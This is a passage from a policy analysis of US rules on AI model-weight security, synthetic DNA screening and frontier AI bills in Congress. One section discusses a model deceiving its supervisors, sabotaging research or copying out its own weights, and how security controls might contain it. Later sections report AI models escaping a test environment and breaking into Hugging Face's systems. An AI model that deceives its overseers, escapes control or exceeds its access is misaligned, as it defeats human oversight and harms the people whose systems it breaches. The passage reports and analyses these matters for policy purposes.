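| Who must comply? | Anyone exporting the weights of covered closed models; approved operators storing them abroad | No developer, unless it sells to the national security agencies |
| What must they do? | Obtain a license or qualify for an exception; meet security conditions for storage | Nothing; willing companies receive help |
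| Which dangers are covered? | Theft and diversion, mainly to China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Theft, distillation and other threats to the security of AI systems |
| Who checks? | BIS, with yearly certificates from outside assessors | No named body for companies' own security |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of approved status, refusal of licenses, penalties under export law | Nothing for refusing help; possible loss of government contracts for suppliers |
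| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By decision of the Commerce Department | By decision of the president; a company can also leave a partnership |

The export rule meets the definition of a binding rule in every row but the last. An announcement two days before the compliance date effectively cancelled it. Except for the security duties Congress has placed on defense contractors, the later security measures are less demanding for developers than Biden's were, even though the models had become far more valuable to steal.

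The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may oversee the partnerships. Legislators could at least ask how many companies have joined and what level of security they have reached, without publishing details that would help a thief.

### When the threat is the model itself

Critics who worry about loss of control object that security measures against outsiders do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Developers use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments, often before anyone outside has seen them. A model with unwanted aims could sabotage research or deceive its supervisors even if its weights never left the company's servers.

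The objection is partly right. In the memorandum, the White House defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. A model that lies to its operators could meet that definition, as long as nobody had stolen it, tampered with it or taken it offline. The White House does ask for controllability in the government's own systems, but the memorandum doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model.

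Defenders of weight security can reply that some of the measures against theft also help contain the model itself. A model that tries to copy itself to an outside server faces the same limit on outgoing data as a human thief. If its agents use employees' passwords, it resembles a disloyal insider, and a rule requiring two people to approve sensitive actions would hinder it too. At SL5, it would have no outside connection through which to escape.

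How much of this benefit remains depends on which security measures a rule requires. The 2025 export rule's limits on outgoing data would have guarded against theft by anyone and against a model copying out its own weights, while its exclusion of staff with a history in the Chinese military would have done nothing about the second risk.

### Shutting out independent researchers

Secrecy could also make models less safe by excluding outside researchers who might find their flaws. Researchers can test a model's answers with only an ordinary account, but to learn why it gives those answers, they need to see its internal calculations, which produce a great deal of data.

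Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which represents every token (roughly a word or part of one) as 10,000 two-byte numbers. A full record of these numbers takes 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token conversation. The export rule placed extra restrictions on any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months. For 2 terabytes of weights, that means any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second. At that speed, the researcher would wait more than four hours for the record of one short conversation.

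The rule did allow faster connections through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A developer could build one for researchers, or let them do their analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the results. RAND recommends restricted interfaces because they let people work with a model without being able to copy it. The LLaMA leak shows why developers would want such precautions. Meta had given researchers the model file itself, which soon became available for anyone to download.

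Strong security is compatible with outside research only if the developer agrees to give researchers access. Neither the export rule nor Memorandum 11 gave researchers a right to that access. A company that doesn't want its model examined can cite national security when it refuses, and outsiders have little chance of telling whether the concern is real.

At the highest security levels, the conflict is harder to avoid. SL5 calls for protection as strong as that given to top-secret intelligence, which would make it difficult for most academics and nearly all foreigners to work on site. Many would study open-weight models instead, and CAISI judged in July 2026 that the best of these was probably Chinese. Protecting know-how as well as weights could do even more harm, because know-how includes methods for making models safe, which other developers can't adopt if the inventors keep them secret.

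## Screening studies: checking orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening places no duties on AI developers, so the race argument hardly applies to it. If security arguments can lead to binding rules at all, they should be able to do so for screening.

### What a supplier does with an order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. The customer submits a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories instead make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

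A supplier that screens its orders goes through four steps:

1. **Compare the sequence.** Software looks for matches with "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide to the federal framework of 2024, suppliers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides but could choose their own software.
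2. **Check the customer.** The supplier verifies who the buyer is and, if the sequence raises concern, whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it.
3. **Decide.** Staff fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.
4. **Report and keep records.** The supplier tells the authorities about suspicious orders and keeps a record that investigators can consult later.

The customer check matters so much because most of the orders the software flags are harmless. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 20 come from people who mean harm. If the software flags 97% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones, staff will see about 19 dangerous orders among roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones will come from vaccine researchers and others with good reason to study a pathogen, so someone still has to judge the customers.

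### Why AI enters

Chatbots could help people with little training plan work that once required an experienced biologist, a danger CAISI tries to measure with its biology tests. Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, raise a different problem because they can propose proteins that don't exist in nature. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most screening systems rely on databases of known threats, so they become less reliable when an order doesn't closely resemble any known threat.

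Screening works the same way whichever AI model a customer has used, even a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards, because anyone who wants to turn a design into a real molecule still needs DNA. This makes screening attractive even to people who think China would ignore any rule on AI.

### Two tests of screening

In the best-known test of suppliers, MIT researchers, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the companies had shipped the order. The pieces could not infect anyone as they were. In a brief for a Senate bill on screening, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites a 2024 STAT article about how easily people can buy such fragments.

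The result is alarming but hard to interpret. Some suppliers may not have screened the order at all, while others may have recognized the sequence and decided they could trust the buyer. No federal screening requirement had yet come into force, so the exercise measured what companies did voluntarily.

The Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., Science, October 2025) tested the screening software instead. The researchers started with 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They then ran the variants through four screening programs of the kind that suppliers use. Detection rates varied widely, and the weakest program flagged only about a quarter of the variants.

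The researchers told the software's developers about the problem and worked with them on a fix before publishing. The updated programs flagged an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original proteins.

The improvement is real, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the lower one is for the weakest program and the higher one is an average across programs for the most plausible variants. The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The study is still good evidence that developers can fix screening software quickly once someone finds a flaw, and that people need to keep looking for flaws.

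Better screening software helps only if suppliers use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would mean that 72% of all suppliers catch a dangerous order. A voluntary system could therefore improve a great deal while more than a quarter of suppliers still miss such orders.

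### The 2024 framework and the 18-month gap

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then led to a condition on federal research funding. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage AI's risks while gaining its benefits in biology. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines for making them, from suppliers that followed the framework.

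A supplier could vouch for its own compliance by posting a statement on its website or sending one to its customer and the funding agency, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) explains. The framework was due to become stricter in October 2026, when suppliers would have to check shorter stretches of DNA and a wider range of sequences.

Researchers were to be required to check their suppliers from April 26, 2025. Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework. He wanted a stricter version. The order called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy to extend screening to buyers without federal money, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Americans for Responsible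 Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) notes that the order gave the administration 180 days, until early November 2025, to produce legislative proposals.

The replacement framework was due in August 2025 but came out 15 months late. A few weeks before the deadline, the administration's own Action Plan had called for enforceable screening and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

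In the meantime, it was unclear whether the old framework still applied. A 2026 analysis for the California Legislature noted that Trump's order had not explicitly rescinded the framework, but that Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), however, stated in February that suppliers serving federally funded researchers already had to screen orders. Trump's order was meant to strengthen the rule, but it left the rule's status uncertain for 18 months while AI models were improving quickly.

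### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced suppliers' promises with outside verification. NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems, and the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

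To get on the list, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that NIST has verified
- verify its customers' identities
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also carries penalties that few universities could ignore. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a violation can cost a researcher federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and can count against the researcher's whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and allows triple damages.

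New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Suppliers must report to the government, whereas the Action Plan proposes that they share information with one another.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's reporting, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt thought it would make DNA harder to misuse but criticized some of the policy's wording as vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. She regards screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

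The policy does not cover buyers without federal money. A supplier that serves buyers with and without federal money may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but it is not required to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

Funding is another weak point. NIST has to write the standards, test the systems and try to fool suppliers with mock orders, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will be fully in force in October 2027. Endy doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. If its tests come late or are too easy, suppliers will get official approval for screening that may be no better than before.

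### Bills that would bind every supplier

A president can cut off funding to a laboratory that breaks the rules, but needs clearer authority to regulate a private company's purchases. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for Congress to grant that authority. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741).

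The bill would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment to make it, to people in the United States. Within a year of passage, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue regulations requiring sellers to screen orders and customers. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals, and a seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, it could lose its approved status and face a court order, with damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company. Commerce would set up a way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers without exposing customers' private information.

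The senators included some concessions to industry. Universities with good records could get faster review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The maximum damages are also modest for a large company, though losing approved status would hurt the company more because federally funded researchers could no longer buy from it.

S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. The merged bill would also cover sales by American suppliers to foreign customers. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have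 to reintroduce it.

The House did pass a third bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (H.R. 3029), in July 2026. It supports research and technical standards at NIST but does not require suppliers to follow them. In a summary, Republicans on the House Science Committee recommend the bill for strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

Some state legislators have tried on their own to make screening compulsory. California's AB 1864, which reached the floor of both houses in August 2026, would bar companies from selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state unless they follow the federal framework (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026)). CalMatters' *AB 1864* lists penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The May version of the bill referred to the 2024 framework, which the White House has since replaced,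 so a state that adopts a federal standard can end up enforcing an outdated version.

### The six questions at each stage

| Question | Framework (April 2024) | Order 14292 (May 2025) | National policy (November 2026) | S. 3741 (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding | Federal agencies, which had to write a new rule | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the US |
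| What must they do? | Buy from suppliers that state they screen | Revise or replace the framework | Buy from approved suppliers, which must use verified screening | Screen orders and customers |
| Which dangers are covered? | Pathogens and toxins | The same | The same, with checks on shorter orders | The same, with priority for possible pandemic pathogens |
| Who checks? | Suppliers vouch for themselves | No one until the new rule appeared | NIST tests; the health department lists approved suppliers | Auditors under a Commerce Department system |
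| What follows a breach? | Funding at risk, but weak enforcement | Nothing for a missed deadline | Loss of funding for up to five years; fraud claims | Loss of approved status, court orders, damages |
| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By the White House, as happened | By presidential order | By the White House | Only by act of Congress, though Commerce could soften the details |

The November policy is stricter than the 2024 framework on almost every point and covers at least as wide a range of dangers. Screening is therefore the clearest exception so far to the Trump administration's pattern of replacing Biden's requirements with voluntary measures. The policy is still not a binding rule, because a laboratory or supplier can opt out by giving up federal research money, whether it receives that money directly or through its customers. S. 3741 would remove that option.

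### How much of this rests on China

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, made the fullest case for treating biotechnology as a contest with China. In its April 2025 report, the commission warned that China was moving toward dominance and that the United States had about three years to respond. It asked for $15 billion over five years. The plan was mainly meant to build up American industry, and screening was a small part of it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative later proposed that at least 1–2% of federal biotechnology investment, or $150 million to $300 million of the $15 billion, go to biosafety and biosecurity.

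The Commission nonetheless influenced the Senate bill, S. 3741. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace the bill partly to the Commission's recommendation to reform federal oversight of biosecurity. The Commission has endorsed the bill (NSCEB, 2026).

The bill never names China, although Cotton is one of the Senate's best-known China hawks. Its first finding is that the United States risks losing its lead in biotechnology to "foreign adversaries", but the findings that justify screening are about "bad actors" and new pathogens. Neither sponsor mentions China in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Cotton talks about American innovation and leadership, and Klobuchar talks about bioweapons.

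The sponsors probably didn't need to mention China to argue for screening. A legislator can easily picture a terrorist ordering a virus through the mail, and the danger would be the same if China had no biotechnology industry. The talk of leadership does more to justify other parts of the bill, such as simpler federal oversight and a program at NIST for testing new forms of regulation.

The China argument does support the screening duty in one respect. A law that covers every sale to an American customer also covers Chinese suppliers that want American business. The Washington Examiner piece includes this argument, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expects access to the American market to encourage screening abroad without a treaty. A funding condition has some of the same effect, but a foreign supplier whose American customers are all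 private would have no reason to comply. Some members of Congress would rather keep Chinese suppliers out of the American market. In 2025 the House committee on China renewed its concerns about the work that GenScript, a gene-synthesis company with ties to China, does with American firms, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Screening rules would not settle that dispute, because they apply to the people who buy DNA and the dispute is about a company that sells it.

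Supporters of the weaker bill have also appealed to competitiveness. When the House passed H.R. 3029, Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of its science committee, said the country must keep "leading the world in innovation" while protecting national security (House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). Cotton used much the same language, but Babin was supporting voluntary standards, so legislators can use the argument whether they want a binding rule or want to avoid one.

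Industry support seems to explain more of the progress. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, which all sell or have sold synthetic DNA, endorsed S. 3741. Companies that already screen pay for it while competing with others that don't, so a universal rule would help them. This makes the bill's supporters a Baptists-and-bootleggers coalition, in which people who want a rule on principle are joined by businesses that would gain from it. Critics worry that large suppliers could shape the rules to keep out small ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that the market is fragmented, that cheap screening tools are available and that regulators could adjust the standards for different kinds of business. Frontier AI developers that already test their models could in principle support a universal rule for the same reason, but a DNA supplier doesn't have to worry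 that screening will make it lose a race to a more powerful product.

Changing the framing does not seem to have been enough by itself. In 2023 two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act as part of a health security agenda, and it died in committee. S. 3741 has a Republican sponsor and the support of a national security commission and major suppliers, but it was still in committee in November 2026.

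## The record in Congress: frontier AI bills framed around national security

Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to place duties on the companies that build frontier models, often citing national security. Neither chamber had passed such a bill by mid-November 2026.

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which can amend and approve it at a meeting called a markup. It then needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Most bills never get a markup, so a committee's approval shows some real support.

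### Romney's two proposals

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent Senate leaders a framework for dealing with extreme AI risks. They focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons that foreign adversaries or terrorists might build with AI's help.

Under the framework, developers of the largest models would have to notify an oversight body before training, protect the models from theft and obtain a license before release. Companies that sell large amounts of advanced computing hardware would have to check their customers. The senators did not settle who would enforce these rules, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new body. The framework carried no penalties because it was an outline.

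The four senators used a security argument and still asked for licensing, which is about as strict a duty as anyone in Congress has proposed for AI developers. But the argument narrowed their proposal, since loss of control was not among the four dangers they named.

On December 19, 2024, the same senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the outline into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models before release and block any that lacked adequate safeguards.

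The bill lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired. No committee could realistically have taken it up over Christmas, so its failure is poor evidence against the framing.

### The Energy Department testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over information on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

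One reason to choose the Energy Department is that it already has secure computers and scientists with security clearances, because it runs the national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons.

The bill has the same weakness as the invented statute at the start of this discussion. It requires a developer to submit to the test but sets no pass mark, so a model that does badly could still go on sale. Hawley seems to have wanted something fairly modest. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

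Testing under S. 2938 would cover dangers that include loss of control, adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, and harm to civil liberties and jobs. Its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, have mostly argued that AI companies can't be trusted to test themselves. China plays little part in the case for the bill, although Hawley is a China hawk who had introduced a separate bill in January 2025 to cut AI ties with the country. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not reached the floor when its sponsors began pressing for a vote a year later.

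### The CAISI bill

The bill that got furthest, from California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026.

Members disagreed only about resources. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress had appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more money but did not want the number to "undermine future progress on the bill".

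An authorization only permits spending. Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and could provide less than the authorized amount.

The new name suggests that the sponsors thought "security" would help, but the unanimous vote is weak evidence that it did. The committee also unanimously approved most of the other AI bills before it that day, including several with no obvious security purpose. One, which passed 29 to 0, would put into law a shared computing resource for academic researchers. Others would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for federal data, voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary program for tracking flaws. Only two bills received any votes against them, one on teaching children about AI and one on measuring the energy and water that data centers use.

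None of the bills that passed easily required anything of AI developers. This explains the CAISI vote better than the bill's security language does, because it also explains the votes on the computing resource and the voluntary guidelines. At least one disputed amendment also never came up. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she held back an amendment to the data center bill about effects on nearby communities because the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it. A unanimous vote at such a meeting shows only that members could agree on the bills in front of them.

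Within a month of the vote, Obernolte introduced a second bill that used similar language about American leadership but would bind developers. It did not have comparable success. The two bills differ in other ways, since the second would also displace state laws and went first to a different committee, but the framing evidently helps less with imposing duties on AI companies than with creating a center to test them.

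The CAISI bill could still matter if a later Congress required developers to use the center.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's binding bill began as a draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. The 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined duties for frontier developers with the CAISI and research-computing provisions, monitoring of AI's effects on jobs, and a long extension of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks.

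Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including from models they use internally. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased weights. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

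The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Safety advocates had wanted many of its federal duties, but several attacked it for preempting state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

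On July 23 the same six members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill supplies legislative text for one part of the draft. It is the most developed federal attempt at a binding rule for frontier developers.

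The bill has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
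- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. They must also hire a government-licensed verification organization, which can see their unredacted records at any time.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. Breaking most of these duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

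The spending test closes a gap in the June draft, because a rule based on revenue alone would not cover a developer that spends billions on training before it has much to sell. But a company that cheaply copies a stronger model's abilities might still fall below all three tiers.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers would have to report stolen weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. These provisions cover much more of the original safety agenda than CAISI's published tests do.

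The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ran a suspended model throughout a 90-day order could owe $900 million. Willful violations would be crimes.

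The bill would limit the government as well as the companies, because Section 8 would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan presented the bill's openness as an advantage, telling a September meeting that it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The bill would subject an emergency power to hearings, deadlines and judges, whereas securitization theory predicts secrecy and exceptional powers.

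Parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would favor developers. Section 3 would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill grants no power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold because a dangerous model may soon need fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

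The standard for adequate safeguards is also vague. A verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the definition doesn't specify which benefits count. A developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them, which would make competition with China part of the assessment of each model.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that companies choose their own safety limits applies only in part. Large developers would still select the risk thresholds in their frameworks, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and verifiers would have to prove their independence from the industry. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It would have a defense if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which gives verifiers a reason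 to document problems they find.

The preemption clause also changed, and would now cover new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, verification and incident reporting rather than all state laws on AI development. Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Her office's summary includes no end date, although Roll Call still described a three-year limit in September.

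None of the six sponsors mentioned China in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte wanted the United States to remain "the global leader in AI", and Trahan wanted to keep it competitive. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest to the China argument when she said both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". But she devoted more of her statement to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, did not mention competition and called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

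The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

### The shutdown bill

The breakout that Houchin mentioned also helped draw attention to another bill. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out complex cyberattacks when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 23, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models.

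The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to have a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

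This narrow bill addresses the loss of human control over AI, a danger that most security-framed measures leave out. Lieu argued for it by warning that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention. Moran said AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. Neither appealed to competition with China in the statements Roll Call quotes. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill.

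A kill switch works only on copies the developer controls. If someone has stolen the weights, or the model has copied itself to another company's servers, those copies will keep running after the developer shuts down its own data center. So the bill would complement weight security but could not replace it.

Congress would also have to reconcile the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce Secretary restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A Homeland Security order to shut down a model that had escaped control would probably be such a restriction.

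The four House and Senate bills from 2025 and 2026 compare as follows.

| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal | CAISI bill | FRONTIER Act | Lieu–Moran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of the most advanced systems | No developer | Developers above the computing threshold, with more duties for larger ones | Companies that the cybersecurity agency selects |
| What must they do? | Take part in testing and supply information | Nothing | Publish frameworks and reports, accept audits, obey emergency orders | Be able to shut a model down, and do so when ordered |
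| Which dangers are covered? | Loss of control, weapons, harm to liberties and jobs | Whatever CAISI tests | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Emergencies including loss of control |
| Who checks? | Energy Department | CAISI, if developers cooperate | Commerce, auditors and licensed verifiers | Homeland Security |
| What follows a breach? | At least $1 million a day and no release | Nothing | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
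| How easily can it be withdrawn? | Ends after seven years unless renewed | Only by act of Congress | By act of Congress, though officials can raise the thresholds | By act of Congress, though the agency can narrow who is covered |

### The push for votes in September 2026

The best chance of a law before the November elections lay in private talks among Senators John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, a Democrat. Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz controls his committee's, so a bill from the three would have had an easier route than any of the other bills. Thune and Klobuchar had also taken a bill on AI innovation and accountability through the committee in the previous Congress.

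Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, largely prompted the new effort when he resigned and warned that a race among AI companies to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes this account to people who knew about the negotiations. Coxon gave the race among companies, rather than one between countries, as a reason to regulate them.

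On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He supported global standards even if they slowed the growth of AI abilities. His position made it harder for opponents of binding rules to claim that the industry could not accept them, though a company may prefer one federal law it helped shape to many state laws.

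*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were again at odds over how far it should go.

The senators were considering a draft bill with a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking such steps, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

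A duty of care is flexible, because what counts as reasonable can change as models do. But a developer wouldn't know in advance exactly what it had to do, and a Commerce Secretary friendly to developers could accept very little as proof that it had complied. The FRONTIER Act gives much more detail on both the requirements and the proof.

Other members tried to use the moment to push for action on AI. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as saying that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer systems. Hawley was also opening an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu promoted his kill switch and privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the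 House.

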